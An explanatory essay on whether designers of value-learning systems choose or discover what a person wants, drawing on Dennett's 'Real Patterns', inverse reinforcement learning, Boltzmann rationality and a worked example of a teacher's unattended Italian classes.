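# Do designers choose or discover what a person wants? Dennett's purpose-dependent patterns and value learning

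## Reading a person's wants from what they do

Value learning is a branch of artificial intelligence research on building systems that infer what people want from evidence about them and act on the result. It shares a problem with older work in the philosophy of mind on how people work out one another's beliefs and desires. In *Real Patterns* (1991), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a person's behaviour can support more than one account of what she believes and wants, with no deeper fact to settle which is correct. Others have applied his argument, which was about predicting people, to value learning, where someone has to choose one account before a system can act.

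The problem is familiar from ordinary life. Suppose that Ruth, a primary school teacher, has enrolled in a twenty-class Italian course on Tuesday evenings each September for four years. She went to six classes the first year, then four, five and three, and always stopped by November. Her sister Joan thinks that Ruth wants to learn Italian but is too tired after a day with thirty children. Her husband Colin thinks that Ruth wants quiet evenings at home and enrols only because she is still in a holiday mood each September. Joan and Colin agree about what Ruth did on all eighty Tuesdays, and both expect her to enrol and stop again next year. But Joan would like to pay for a tutor on Saturday mornings, whereas Colin would like to hide the brochure so that Ruth doesn't enrol.

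Joan and Colin each have an interpretation of Ruth, a set of beliefs and desires they attribute to her to make sense of what she does. Each of them also leaves part of the data unexplained and treats it as noise, meaning error or accident. Joan writes off sixty-two missed classes as lapses, and Colin writes off four enrolments. Nobody can identify the noise in Ruth's Tuesdays without first taking some view of what she wants, since the missed classes that Joan discounts are Colin's main evidence.

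### The intentional stance

Joan and Colin are taking what Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means predicting something by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) introduced the idea with the example of a chess computer. An opponent could in principle calculate the computer's next move from the physics of its circuits, or from its program, assuming the program runs as designed. But the best chess programs of the time were already too complicated for even their own programmers to use either method. The opponent's best hope was to work out the most rational move, given the rules and goals of chess, and expect the computer to make it.

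Ten years later, in *True Believers* (1981), Dennett set out the procedure. The interpreter decides to treat the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will do whatever would serve those wants if those beliefs were true. For beliefs, Dennett's rule is to credit a person with every truth that bears on her interests and that her experience has put within her reach; a false belief needs a special explanation of how she came to hold it. For desires, the interpreter begins with things that nobody needs a reason to want, such as food, comfort and staying alive, and adds whatever the person takes to be a means to them. The interpreter assumes perfect rationality at first and revises that assumption downward as the evidence requires. Dennett observed that when a prediction fails, people first suppose that the other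 person hadn't heard, or that she cared more about something else, and only afterwards that she was being irrational.

Beliefs and desires therefore have to be inferred together. If Ruth leaves her umbrella at home, she may think it will stay dry or she may not mind getting wet, and an observer can't tell which from that alone.

A designer could simply ask Ruth. Dennett counts what a person freely says she wants as the best evidence of a specific desire, but he adds that speech often makes people more definite than their wishes were. In his example, a customer orders baked beans and the waiter asks how many. Declaring a wish may also give a person a new interest in getting exactly what she declared. Ruth's "yes, I want to learn Italian" is therefore strong evidence, but it may be more definite than the desire behind it.

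Dennett's argument that the intentional stance works rests mostly on its predictive power. He imagines a Martian who can calculate the motion of every particle on Earth and doesn't attribute beliefs or desires to people. Mrs Gardner learns by telephone that the caller is bringing the boss home within the hour, and she asks the caller to bring a bottle of wine. A human listener predicts that a car will soon pull up with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian can make the same prediction only by computing everything that happens on the way, including the braking that averts a collision at a junction. The human's success would look like magic to him. Dennett concludes that the Martian has missed something objective, a pattern in human affairs that one can describe only from the intentional stance.

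Dennett's easy answer to why people are predictable in this way is that evolution designed human beings to believe and want, by and large, what they ought to, though he calls this answer uninformative. A better answer would describe the machinery in the brain, and in 1981 he thought nobody could yet give one. He expected some version of the "language of thought" hypothesis to prove correct, on which the brain holds a sentence-like state for each belief. But he denied that the success of the stance showed the hypothesis to be true. Joan and Colin therefore have no obvious way to settle their disagreement. If Ruth's brain contained something like the sentence "I want to learn Italian", a good enough neuroscientist might find it, but someone using the stance could predict her behaviour perfectly well even if her brain contained nothing of the kind.

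One objection to the stance is that it fits anything. A lectern could be described as an agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett replies that this description yields no predictions about the lectern that people didn't already have, whereas the stance yields a great many about human beings, animals and chess programs. He says we are free to choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it then works is an objective fact. He also grants that it gives no stable account of what people believe or want when they hold contradictory beliefs or deceive themselves. A woman who pays every year for classes she doesn't attend may be close to such a case.

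### From behaviour to a reward function

In value learning, the designers write down as formulas what Joan and Colin do by habit. They supply an assumption about how wants lead to behaviour, and an algorithm uses it to infer a person's wants from evidence of their behaviour. The result is a reward function, a rule that represents what an agent wants by giving each outcome a number. The system then acts to bring about outcomes with high numbers.

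The clearest case of reading wants from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward function and the system learns by trial and error to score well on it. This is simple for chess, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. But nobody knows what numbers to write for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, as Rawat and Rust (2026) note in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field and its counterpart in economics. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the inverse task as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Engineers can then train a system on that reward function, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes.

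Engineers often copy the behaviour directly, which is simpler. They prefer a reward function when the system has to outperform the people it learned from or handle situations that nobody has demonstrated. Ng and Russell also favoured reward functions because they often describe behaviour much more briefly than a list of what the person does in every situation. The human listener in Mrs Gardner's kitchen likewise needs a shorter description than the Martian does.

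Millions of people have supplied this kind of evidence by driving. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), Barnes and colleagues inferred travellers' route preferences from recorded trips and used them to recommend routes, which improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent worldwide. The preferences reflect trade-offs among traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery that drivers did not have to state. According to Rawat and Rust, who knew of no larger published application, the model had 360 million parameters and learned from 110 million trips.

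The assumed link between wants and behaviour is the step that matters most for Ruth. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call this link the planner. A planner p is the assumed process, including its faults, that turns a reward function R into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The policy fully specifies what the person does in each situation. An observer can at best see π, and must assume some p to infer R.

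The usual choice is a planner that is rational apart from random slips. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give its standard form, which researchers call Boltzmann rationality. Applied to Ruth's Tuesdays, it gives the probability that she goes to class as

P(class) = exp(β · r(class)) / [exp(β · r(class)) + exp(β · r(home))]

where r is the reward of each option and β measures how rational she is. At β = 0 she might as well toss a coin. As β grows, she almost always takes the option with the higher reward.

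Ruth went to 18 classes out of 80. The natural logarithm of her odds of going, 18 to 62, is about −1.24, so under the formula β · [r(class) − r(home)] equals −1.24. For any positive β, staying at home has the higher reward, which is Colin's interpretation. Suppose the designers instead use a planner with a specific fault, in which tiredness after work takes 2 off the log-odds of going out on a school night, whatever Ruth wants. The same record then gives β · [r(class) − r(home)] = −1.24 + 2 = 0.76, so the class has the higher reward, which is Joan's interpretation. Both planners reproduce Ruth's attendance rate exactly. The 2 is invented for this example, and a study of tired teachers might support or refute it.

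Even the random part of the standard planner can be interpreted in more than one way. Some methods treat a departure from the best option as the person's mistake. Rawat and Rust explain that economists usually attribute it to something the person could see and the observer couldn't. On the economists' interpretation, Ruth missed class for a reason nobody recorded, such as a headache or a bus that didn't come, rather than by mistake. Both approaches use choice probabilities of the same general form.

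Many human failings are systematic rather than random, as Armstrong and Mindermann stress, and a system that treats a repeated mistake as random error will draw the wrong conclusion about what the person wants. If Joan is right, Ruth's tiredness causes this kind of mistake. It recurs every Tuesday, so observing her on more Tuesdays won't average out its effect.

Designers must also account for a person's beliefs, because a reward function covers only the desires in an interpretation. Economists often assume that people's expectations match the true probabilities, which is close to Dennett's rule of crediting a person with the relevant truths. Sometimes researchers can hold the wants fixed and infer the beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players in which researchers assumed that servers want to win the game, and so could estimate what the servers believed about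 their chances with each direction of serve. This is harder to do for most people, whose wants are less clear.

Designers sometimes have good grounds for the link they pick. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a study of how robots learn from human demonstrations, drops the usual assumption that one setting of the rationality parameter covers everything a demonstrator does. The researchers asked people for extra demonstrations with attention to particular features of the task. For those demonstrations, they set the parameter high on the features they had asked about and low on the rest. They chose these settings, but they based them on what they knew about the demonstrators.

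Learning from comparisons works the same way. A person sees two outputs and picks the one she prefers. Jeon and colleagues treat the pick as an approximately rational choice between two robot motions and use the formula above, with the motions in place of "class" and "home". The steps are the same when the outputs are two written answers from a chatbot. Designers infer a reward function from the person's judgements, using an assumption about how those judgements reflect what she wants. A hurried or flattered judge raises the same difficulty as a tired teacher.

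### What "choose" and "discover" would require

Researchers in this field mostly describe their work as discovery. Ng and Russell wrote of "ascertaining" the reward function that a natural system optimises, and Rawat and Rust write of "uncovering" preferences. None of their methods can start until someone has chosen a planner, which is an assumption about how a person's wants lead to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that even perfect knowledge of a person's behaviour does not determine the planner and the reward function behind it. This raises the question of whether designers who choose a planner are finding out what the person wants or partly deciding it.

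If designers discover what Ruth wants, there must be a fact about what she wants that existed before they arrived and doesn't change with their purposes. That fact must make one planner right and its rivals wrong, including rivals that predict her behavior equally well. Something must also count as evidence for the fact, even if nobody has collected that evidence yet. Designers could then be mistaken about what Ruth wants even if their product worked and sold.

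Designers can choose a formula without choosing what Ruth wants, just as a doctor can choose a blood test without choosing the diagnosis. They would be deciding what she wants only if everything that anyone could learn about her, including what she says and what happens in her brain, still left at least two planners that would lead a system to treat her differently. The designers would then have to choose between them on other grounds, such as what the product is for or how much unexplained behaviour they will accept. If the planners are tied only because nobody has looked hard enough, the designers are guessing, and the guess can turn out false. The "partly" in the question allows for evidence to settle much of the matter. Evidence might rule out nearly every interpretation of Ruth (nothing she has done suggests that she wants to learn Finnish) and still not rule out Joan's or Colin's.

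## Dennett's case that one record can hold several real patterns

Dennett wrote "Real Patterns" to address whether beliefs exist. He complained that most philosophers allowed only two answers, that beliefs are as real as viruses or that they are a superstition. He wanted a position in between, modelled on the centre of gravity. Nobody could cut the centre of gravity out of a chair, but anyone who knows where it is can work out whether the chair will tip over. He compared it with a point he made up, the centre of the smallest sphere around every sock he had ever lost, which is defined just as exactly but is no use to anyone. On his view, people have reason to call an abstract thing real when it helps them describe and predict what happens.

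To show what this involves, Dennett began with printed dots rather than beliefs. He claimed only that a view similar to his view of beliefs is demonstrably right about dots, and so might well be right about beliefs.

### Six frames of dots

Dennett printed six rectangular frames, labelled A to F, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. The same program produced them all by printing ten black dots, then ten white, and so on along each row, which gives five black squares separated by white gaps. He called this pattern "bar code". The program also changed some of the dots at random, and the frames differ only in the amount of this noise. Bedau and Humphreys (2008), in *Emergence*, an anthology that includes the paper, give the rates as 25 per cent for frame A, 10 for B, 25 for C, 1 for D, 33 for E and 50 for F.

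In frame D the squares are almost perfect. In frame F nobody can see them, and readers have to take Dennett's word that the same program produced both frames. Dennett argues that a pattern is by definition something an observer could in principle recognise, so an "indiscernible pattern" is close to a contradiction. He therefore resists saying that bar code must still be in frame F, hidden under the noise. But he doesn't want the reality of a pattern to depend on anyone's eyesight, so he needs an exact meaning for "in principle".

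He finds one by asking how much information it would take to send a frame to someone who can't see it. The sender could state, dot by dot, whether each is black or white. That takes 900 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. This "bit map" works for any frame, including a random one. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin had defined a series as random if no description of it is appreciably shorter than the series itself. Building on this definition, Dennett says that a real pattern exists in some data if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map. For frame D, the sender could write "ten rows of ninety, ten black, then ten white, and so on, except for dots 57, 88" and a few more.

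Dennett argues that a sender couldn't save even more by transmitting only the letter D, because the code has to work for every possible frame of 900 dots. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ such frames, so giving each its own name would require names as long as the bit map.

Dennett gives no lengths for his descriptions, but a standard formula from information theory allows anyone to estimate them. If the noise flips each dot independently with probability p, the shortest possible code for the errors has an average length of

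900 × H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H(p), the binary entropy, measures how uncertain a dot's colour remains to someone who already knows the pattern. At 50 per cent noise it is one bit per dot, because knowing the bar code pattern doesn't help predict the colour. At 1 per cent it is about 0.08 of a bit. The following figures are calculated from the noise rates and do not come from Dennett's paper.

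| Frame | Noise | Wrong dots expected | Bits needed for the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 225 | about 730 |
| B | 10% | 90 | about 422 |
| C | 25% | 225 | about 730 |
| D | 1% | 9 | about 73 |
| E | 33% | 297 | about 823 |
| F | 50% | 450 | 900 |

The sender must also state the rule for bar code, which adds the same small amount to every frame. Suppose the rule takes 50 bits. Frame D then needs about 123 bits, frame A about 780 and frame E about 873, all fewer than the bit map's 900, but frame F needs 950. Bar code is therefore a real pattern in five of the frames and not in the sixth, although all six have the same origin. The description would stop being shorter than the bit map at about 36 per cent noise, so frame E is only just below the limit.

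These lengths assume a good code. Identifying one of 900 dots by number takes about ten bits. A plain list of exceptions therefore works well for the nine wrong dots in frame D, but would take more than 2,000 bits for the 225 in frame A. A sender who knew no better method would conclude that frame A had no pattern. The sender would be wrong by Dennett's test, which requires only that a shorter description exists, whether or not anyone can come up with it.

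He gives several examples of people missing a pattern that is there. Human eyes have machinery for detecting edges, so bar code is obvious on the page. But if someone translated the dots of frame B into hexadecimal digits, four dots at a time, a reader could hardly tell the result from a random string, because the groups of four would be out of step with the runs of ten. Expert chess players can memorise the position in a real game at a glance, but they do much worse when someone scatters the same pieces over the board at random. A novice finds both boards equally hard. Dennett adds that creatures with different senses or interests might easily notice patterns that people can't, and that those patterns would have been there all along.

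### Three attitudes to noise

Dennett describes three attitudes that people take towards noise at different times. When they want every detail, they describe frame A as bar code with a full list of exceptions. When they care how much noise there is but not where it falls, they count frames A and C as the same pattern, bar code with 25 per cent noise, even though the frames differ at many dots. When they ignore the noise, they describe frame A simply as bar code.

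A copy-editor normally goes further and removes the noise. Dennett illustrated this with a sentence full of deliberate misspellings, which he needed the printer not to correct. He didn't mind which misspellings appeared, as long as there were some.

The college that runs Ruth's Italian course might use all three attitudes. If it charges by the class, its bookkeeper needs the date of every class she attended. Whoever chooses the room needs to know only that she comes to fewer than one class in four. The person who posts the brochures can ignore her absences, because she enrols every September.

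Someone who wants only the rate of noise can describe a frame very briefly. Frame A took about 780 bits with every exception listed, but the rule and a percentage would take little more than 50. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, a discussion of a later collection of Dennett's essays, observes that randomness is easy to compress if one has to reproduce only its statistics, since one can model coin tossing by tossing a coin. Even frame F can be described briefly in this way, because a printer could toss a coin for each dot and produce a frame that matched F in every respect anyone cared about. A short description therefore proves very little when the describer can leave things out.

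In *Is any pattern nonreal?*, McAllister (2026) finds two criteria in Dennett's paper: a real pattern gives a more compact description than the bit map, and it allows better-than-chance predictions about new data. Bar code meets both criteria in frame A, where someone using it to guess the next dot's colour would be right three times in four. The coin-tossing description of frame F does not help predict the next dot's colour.

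### Jones and Brown place their bets

Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who look at the same series of dots and bet on what comes next. Jones uses the bar code pattern as it appears in frame E, with its high rate of noise. He doesn't try to explain the exceptions, but he allows for them when he looks for odds. Brown has found a progression in some of those exceptions. His pattern is much more complicated, but its error rate is only about 5 per cent. Brown tells Jones that what Jones calls noise is really pattern, and that bar code is a mere appearance. Jones replies that he is making at least as much money as Brown with far less work, and that he would be broke if his pattern were an illusion.

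Jones could make more money than Brown despite winning a smaller share of his bets. Suppose, using invented stakes, that each bets £1 at a time at even odds. Out of 100 bets, Jones wins 67 and makes £34, while Brown wins 95 and makes £90. But if Jones can place three bets in the time Brown takes to calculate one, he makes £102 while Brown makes £90.

Brown might object that only one of them has the better description of the data, whatever they earn. There is a standard way to score this, which Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, sets out in his development of Dennett's idea. One adds the number of bits needed to state a model, L(M), to the number needed to state the data once the model is known, L(D|M):

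total description length = L(M) + L(D|M)

The minimum description length principle is to choose the model whose rule and errors together take the fewest bits to record. For 900 dots, Jones needs about 823 bits for his errors and Brown, with a 5 per cent error rate, needs about 258. If Brown's rule is 565 bits longer than Jones's, their totals are equal. On a long enough record, Brown's total will be lower, because he states his rule only once while Jones keeps recording many more errors. A statistician who wanted the shortest exact record would then have a clear reason to prefer Brown.

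But Jones wants to place a lot of bets quickly, not to have the shortest exact record. Gładziejewski accepts that the shortest description is not always the best one for a particular user. It may also matter how much detail a description drops, how accurately it predicts and how much effort it takes to use. The right balance among these depends on the user's goals and limitations.

Dennett makes the same point about people's choices between a simple pattern with a lot of noise and a complicated one with less. The decision, according to Dennett, may depend on

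- how quickly and reliably they can recognise the simple pattern;
- how dangerous errors are;
- how much they can afford to spend on detection and calculation.

His examples concern the burden on the person making the prediction, and he leaves aside the harm an error might do to the person the prediction is about.

People seldom make such decisions deliberately. Dennett holds that genetic evolution has built most of them into the sense organs, and that cultural evolution has built others into the ways people ordinarily talk and think. In an example he borrows from the philosopher William Wimsatt, a bird that eats insects follows them one at a time, whereas an anteater covers an area full of ants and doesn't need to tell one ant from another. People inherit the practice of attributing beliefs and desires in a similar way. Ruth's sister and husband formed a view of her without first deciding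 how much unexplained behaviour to accept.

Scientists sometimes knowingly choose a simpler model over a more accurate one. Engineers use Newton's mechanics for most purposes, although Einstein's is more accurate, because the calculations are easier. Economists treat people in markets as perfectly rational and informed. Dennett thinks a convenient simplification can be attractive even when its error rate is high.

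### Patterns in a world without noise

Before he turns to people, Dennett discusses the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each on or off, and all the cells update together at each tick of a clock. A cell with exactly two of its eight neighbours on stays as it is. If exactly three are on, the cell is on at the next tick. In every other case it is off. Someone who applies this rule cell by cell can predict the grid's future perfectly, with no noise.

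Some arrangements of cells hold together as the grid changes. A "glider" of five cells travels diagonally across it, and an "eater" can destroy a glider in four ticks. A player who thinks in terms of gliders and eaters can predict what will happen without calculating each cell, but she will sometimes be wrong, because stray debris can break up a glider. In principle, enough of these parts would make a working computer. The writer William Poundstone calculated that a self-reproducing one would need about ten trillion cells. Dennett supposes that such a computer is playing chess. Anyone who recognises this can take the intentional stance towards the grid, as she would towards any chess computer, though her predictions may fail if the program plays badly.

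Nothing in the Game of Life is random, but a player who follows gliders still has to allow for error because she has chosen to describe the grid in units larger than single cells. Anyone who takes the intentional stance towards a person has to allow for error for the same reason, having also chosen a coarser description.

### The case of Ella

Brown's pattern in the dots includes Jones's and adds to it, so the two do not really conflict. Dennett argues that patterns found in people can conflict more deeply. He develops the argument against Donald Davidson, an American philosopher whose views were otherwise close to his own. Both accepted W. V. Quine's thesis that two manuals for translating a foreign language could fit all the facts about its speakers equally well and still differ, with no further fact to make one of them correct.

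Davidson thought this was harmless. A temperature of 32 degrees Fahrenheit is also 0 degrees Celsius, and nobody concludes that temperature isn't real. Dennett considered the analogy flawed because people with rival interpretations of someone may disagree about what she will do, whereas the choice of temperature scale never causes disagreement about the weather.

In Dennett's example, Brown and Jones each interpret a woman called Ella. The data are such things as her belief that she should get her queen out early in a game of chess, rather than dots. The two men agree about the general shape of her beliefs and desires, but each has simplified her differently, so they disagree on some points. Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't.

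Dennett asks what their records would look like over a long series of predictions. Both would be right on many, both would be wrong on some, and when they disagreed, each would sometimes be right. To use invented numbers, suppose they answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. Both are right on 80 and both are wrong on 6. They disagree on the other 14 and each is right on 7 of those, so each is right 87 times in total. Ella's suicide is one of the 7 disagreements in which Brown is right.

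An observer who looked only at that event would conclude that Brown had understood Ella and Jones had not. Dennett replies that this does not necessarily follow. Jones attributes his failure to noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether Ella would order the steak or the lobster, and his excuse is as principled as Brown's. Many readers will feel that an error about a death should count for more than an error about a dinner order, and someone deciding whether to keep watch over Ella would certainly have reason to prefer Brown's interpretation. But that reason comes from what the person deciding needs to know, and it doesn't show that Brown was right about Ella's other beliefs and desires.

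The example works only if there is no pattern in who wins. If Brown were usually right about Ella's moods and Jones about her appetite, each could learn from the other, and a single better interpretation would replace both. Dennett rules this out by stipulating that nothing in their wins lets either of them improve. Someone could still average their forecasts, and might predict better than either. But the average wouldn't be an interpretation, because it wouldn't attribute any one set of beliefs and desires to Ella.

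He also considers whether a closer look at Ella would settle the matter. Anyone who could observe her brain carrying out the decision, in the last seconds or fractions of a second before she acted, would have sided with Brown. Dennett grants this, and he grants that enough detail might have predicted the decision even earlier. But an observer who relied on that detail would be predicting Ella from how her brain works or from its physics, rather than taking the intentional stance, and both men had agreed to overlook such details to have something they could use. Anyone who looked would have found early signs of Jones's successes too.

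Dennett concludes that two interpretations of a person could differ substantially in what they attribute to her, and even in what they predict, without any deeper fact making one of them a description of her real beliefs. Their supporters would disagree about which parts of her behaviour were pattern and which were noise. Dennett writes that the choice between the interpretations would be "up to the observer", who would decide on their own practical grounds.

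Dennett claims only that two interpretations could remain equally good. He accepts that in many cases one will eventually prove better, but denies that this must always happen. He invented the woman in his example and gave her a balanced record, and he doesn't describe a real person for whom two interpretations remained equally good.

### Whether the brain could settle it

His conclusion also requires that nothing in Ella's brain settles whether Brown or Jones is right. Jerry Fodor, the chief defender of the "language of thought" hypothesis, believed that a person's behaviour comes from an orderly inner process, which errors and accidents partly obscure. On that view, Ella is like one of the six frames. Dennett's program contained the rule for bar code, and anyone who read the program would find the rule without any noise. Reading Ella's brain would likewise settle the dispute between Brown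 and Jones.

Dennett printed another set of frames to show that a pattern can appear without such a rule behind it. The program first scattered black dots most thickly around five positions in each row, which made dark bands with blurred edges. It then repeatedly picked a vertical strip of three dots at random and changed all three to the majority colour. After enough repetitions, the bands had fairly sharp edges. The result looks much like bar code, although the program contained no instruction to print ten black dots and then ten white. Dennett thought that language makes beliefs look sharper in much the same way, as in his example of the customer who orders baked beans.

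Dennett called his position mild realism and compared it with the views of four other philosophers. In his account, Fodor held that beliefs are real only if they correspond to structures in the brain. Davidson agreed with Dennett that beliefs are real as patterns in behaviour, but Dennett thought he had overlooked that two conflicting patterns might fit the same person. Richard Rorty thought that the pattern existed only in how observers saw the behaviour. Paul Churchland expected neuroscientists to discover a pattern so much better that people would stop believing in beliefs, except perhaps in daily life. Dennett agreed that a description of the brain would explain more of the noise, but he doubted that anyone would find it worth the effort.

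Engel (1995), in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, objected that the notion of a pattern is too indeterminate to support any kind of realism, because Dennett avoids saying exactly how beliefs are related to physical states. He found Davidson's version more realistic, though still inadequate. In Ella's case, the second set of frames makes it plausible that no fact about her brain favours Brown or Jones, but to show this, Dennett would have to give the explanation Engel found missing, of how her beliefs depend on her brain.

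### What an observer can't choose

Dennett's conclusion leaves much less to the observer than it may seem to, because he insists that an interpretation can be plainly wrong. He imagines someone defending a failed interpretation by saying that Ella didn't think the gun was loaded, because she thought the bullets were foil-wrapped chocolates, a fantasy she had because of something else. Each excuse requires another. This defence fails the compression test, since an interpretation that needs a new story for every event is no shorter than a list of the events.

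Dennett also needed to explain why his view didn't make the intentional stance as arbitrary as astrology, which gives its followers an elaborate system of patterns too. He answered that nobody has ever become rich by betting on astrology's patterns, only by selling them to other people. Rorty might have said that the success of ordinary psychology was only something its users had agreed on. Dennett replied that a sailor off the coast of Maine does better with an up-to-date nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas, because the chart shows where the rocks are. In a later reply to his critics, *Back from the Drawing Board*, Dennett (1993) agreed with Rorty that there is no neutral point from which anyone could certify the standards of science, but he chose to keep using them.

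Real patterns also have effects that anyone can test. Dennett suggests that a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window will draw more people in New York than in Tokyo. Changing the colour of the letters will affect the size of the crowd less than changing what passers-by think they mean. Someone who explains the sign's effect by what people believe has found a cause, even if she knows nothing about their brains.

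The observer also can't choose how well a description fits, as Gładziejewski points out. Jones can decide to tolerate errors one time in three, but that doesn't change how often bar code is wrong. Later philosophers have proposed stricter tests of which patterns are real, and McAllister argues that no test can separate real patterns from others. On all of these views, each pattern's error rate is still a fact about the data.

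A pattern can also exist before anyone chooses it. A third person might one day find an interpretation of Ella that is as simple as Brown's or Jones's and predicts her behavior better than either. The pattern would already have existed while Brown and Jones were arguing, and once it was found, both would have a good reason to give up their own interpretations.

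## What it means for a pattern to depend on an interpreter's purposes

When Dennett wrote that the choice of a pattern would be "up to the observer", he could have meant any of three things:

- An interpreter's purposes may select which real pattern she attends to. The bookkeeper at Ruth's college follows the dates of her classes, and the person who posts the brochures follows her enrolments. The record contains both patterns.
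- Her purposes may set the standard by which an attribution counts as correct. A field can be flat enough for a tent but not for a game of bowls, so whether it is correct to call the field flat depends on what someone wants to do there.
- Her purposes may bring the pattern into existence. The stars of Orion form the figure of a hunter only because people drew a hunter around them.

Each of these claims would make a person's wants interest-relative, meaning they depend on the purposes of whoever describes or explains them as well as on the person. But the claims differ greatly in how much they would leave designers to discover. They are easy to confuse because an argument that purposes select a pattern can sound like an argument that purposes create it.

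### What Dennett's text supports

Dennett rejects the idea that purposes create patterns, since on his test a pattern can exist even if nobody ever finds it. He does tie patterns to observers, by a link he calls "loose but unbreakable", but the observer only has to be possible and doesn't need any particular purpose.

Dennett also clearly accepts that people's purposes affect which patterns they pick out. Two people may see different patterns in the same data because they have different interests, and he says that not all such differences should count as disagreements.

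Dennett's view of the standard for correctness is harder to pin down. He writes that beliefs are real enough to call real as long as talk about them predicts behaviour as well as it does, which makes prediction the standard for everyone. The philosopher R. A. Sharpe objected that people often try to understand one another for other reasons, and gave examples from Proust, who explores possible lives in his novels without forecasting anything. Dennett agreed that people also interpret each other to sympathise or to make sense of their own memories, but he thought they could do this only if they could predict each other most of the time. Even the surprises that make a person interesting stand out only because so much else about her is routine. He compared this with chess, which stays interesting because a player using the intentional stance can usually rule out only about nine in ten of an opponent's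 legal moves.

So purposes don't decide whether an interpretation has to predict well, but they help to decide how well is well enough.

In a footnote, Dennett goes a little further. He recalls an earlier example in which two people agree exactly about what a device will do. Both describe it as a simple computer following a table of rules, but they attribute different tables to it. Both also think the device sometimes makes errors, but they disagree about which steps are errors. Dennett says there is no answer to the question of which computer it really is. If he is right, we can call a step a mistake only relative to one of the descriptions.

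Dennett therefore accepts that purposes select patterns, and accepts a limited version of the claim that they set the standard. He doesn't say that "Ella wants to die" is true for Brown and false for Jones.

### Why Willie Sutton robbed banks

Philosophers of science have a useful model of how something can depend on purposes and still be a matter of fact. Alan Garfinkel illustrated it with a story about Willie Sutton, an American bank robber of the 1920s and 1930s. A priest asks Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies that that's where the money is. The blog post *50 words for snow 6 explanations and phenomena* notes that the story is apocryphal and explains that the priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks rather than earning an honest living, but Sutton told him why he robbed them rather than, say, corner shops.

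The priest and Sutton each had an alternative in mind, and an explanation has to identify why things happened as they did instead of that way. The asker's purpose determines which question is being asked, but the answer still depends on the facts. If corner shops had held more cash than banks, Sutton's reply would have been false, whatever anyone wanted to know.

This doesn't make explanation too easy, because someone who looks for a question that a silly explanation answers may not find one. Suppose he says that Sutton robbed banks because Sutton was born on a Sunday. He would need to find an alternative that Sutton would have taken if born on a Monday, and whether there is one doesn't depend on what he wants.

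Hilary Putnam held that all explanation is interest-relative in this way. Grim (1983), in *Meaning, Morality, and the Moral Sciences*, discusses two of his examples, a square peg that won't go into a round hole and a Professor X who turns up naked in a women's dormitory at midnight. Putnam pointed out that the professor was already there, naked, an instant before midnight, and couldn't have dressed or left in time without travelling faster than light. This is true, but it wouldn't satisfy anyone who wanted to know what he was doing there. Putnam later wrote that the opposite of interest-relative is absolute, not objective. An explanation can be objectively correct given what someone wants to know.

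Some of the disagreement between Joan and Colin disappears on this model. Joan's point about tiredness addresses why Ruth stays at home rather than going to class, and Colin's point about her holiday mood addresses why she enrols rather than throwing the brochure away, so both could be true. But Joan and Colin also disagree about whether Ruth would be glad of a tutor. There they give different answers to the same question, as Brown and Jones do when they predict whether Ella will kill herself. The Sutton story can't resolve these disagreements, because it only explains how people with different questions can both be right.

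Purposes also matter because interpreters can project their own wants onto a person, which they can't do with the peg because nobody attributes wants to it. Grim separates Putnam's general point about questions from a narrower one about people, which is that interpreters tend to supply the wants that come most naturally to themselves. In an example Putnam adapted from Quine, a man called Karl sees something, says "gavagai", shoots it, takes it home and eats it. Observers conclude that he wanted a rabbit. Wanting some undetached rabbit parts would explain his behaviour equally well, but the idea seems absurd to people who think in terms of whole rabbits.

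Joan may think that Ruth wants to learn Italian partly because Joan would want to learn it herself. In this way, an interpreter's wants can influence her answer as well as her question, often without her noticing. She can still learn from evidence that she is wrong. Putnam assumes that someone who has gone hours without food wants to eat, and an observer who assumed this about someone who was fasting would soon find out he was wrong.

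### Davidson's temperature scales

In a passage that Dennett quotes, Davidson argues that people use their own sentences to keep track of other people's thoughts, much as they use numbers to keep track of weights or temperatures. Different sets of sentences may do this equally well, as different sets of numbers do. For example, every Celsius reading c corresponds to exactly one Fahrenheit reading, 1.8c + 32, so anyone can translate statements about temperature from one scale to the other without losing information. If Davidson's comparison is right, an interpreter's choice between interpretations hardly matters.

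Dennett accepts much of this. He too regards statements about beliefs as indirect measurements of something spread through the brain and body, an idea he took from Paul Churchland. But he rejects the comparison with scales. No formula converts Brown's interpretation of Ella into Jones's, because the formula would have to turn the prediction that she will kill herself into the prediction that she won't. Ella's case is more like having two thermometers that are wrong equally often, with no third one to show which to trust.

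Dennett prefers an image adapted from Quine, who compared people who grow up speaking the same language to bushes trimmed into identical elephants. The outlines match, but the twigs inside differ, as do the details of the two interpretations of Ella. Dennett sees nothing in Davidson's position that prevents Davidson from accepting that rival interpretations can conflict, although Davidson would then have to admit that the choice between them isn't trivial.

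Davidson's comparison still seems right for some pairs of interpretations. Someone cooking dinner for Karl would buy the same food whether Karl wanted rabbits or undetached rabbit parts. But Joan and Colin would treat Ruth differently, and people who differ only in which scale they use have no reason to act differently.

### Whether every pattern is real

Dennett's position could fail in two opposite ways. There might be so many real patterns that calling one "real" rules nothing out. Or a stricter test might show that only one interpretation of a person is real, leaving the interpreter no choice to make based on their purposes.

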